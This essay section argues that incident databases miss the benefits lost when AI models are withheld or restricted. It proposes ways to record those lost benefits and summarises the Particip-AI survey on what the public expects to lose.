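### Benefits that leave no record

Incident databases cannot show whether a review was too strict. Suppose a hospital is considering a program that reads scans. In a year, the program would find 50 cancers that doctors would have missed, and miss five that they would have found. If the hospital uses the program, some of those five errors may be recorded in a database, but nobody will file a report about the 50 patients who got earlier treatment. If the hospital rejects it, no incident will be recorded, even though 45 more people will have an undiagnosed cancer.

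Even reviewers who score expected benefits, as some scientists propose for biological models, therefore have few past results to check their scores against.

Developers could keep some of the missing records themselves. When they withhold or restrict a model, they could write down the benefits they expect people to lose and set a date for a review. They could sample the requests their safeguards blocked and estimate how many were legitimate. They could also learn from temporary withdrawals. When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, its customers could have reported which work stopped and which continued with other tools. But these methods capture only benefits that somebody was already seeking. They would have missed GPT-2's use for programming if nobody outside OpenAI had been able to try the model.

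Researchers can also ask the public what it would lose. Mun, Jiang and colleagues, in *Particip-AI*, surveyed 295 Americans of varied ages and ethnic backgrounds. The participants read descriptions of a technology much like current generative AI and of a more powerful version five to ten years away. They thought of tasks for both and chose the one they expected AI to change most. They then answered questions about two futures:

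- **If developers build it:** what good could it do, what harm could come from failure or from misuse, who would be most affected, and how large would each effect be?
- **If nobody builds it, or a government bans it:** what harm and what good would follow, for whom, and how much?

Finally, the participants decided whether developers should build the application. This decision was more closely related to their views on what would happen without it than with it. A review that covers only the effects of a release would therefore leave out what seems to have mattered most to these participants.

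The survey also broadened the list of benefits and harms. Participants often wanted help with everyday life or with problems in society, whereas companies mostly develop AI for business. Participants also worried about losing trust in institutions, a harm that experts tend to leave off their lists. Some saw advantages in not developing a use, and some were wary of expecting technology to solve social problems.

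These answers are still guesses about the future. Participants each judged a use they had proposed, which may have made its loss seem more important. They also answered the questions about not developing it just before their final decision, so those questions were fresh in their minds. Mun and colleagues found a correlation, which does not show that thinking about lost benefits changes anyone's decision. To test that, researchers could give the questions about not developing the use to a random half of the participants. Developers could also put similar questions to people whose applications for restricted access they have refused. These people know what they wanted the model for and can later report whether they managed without it.
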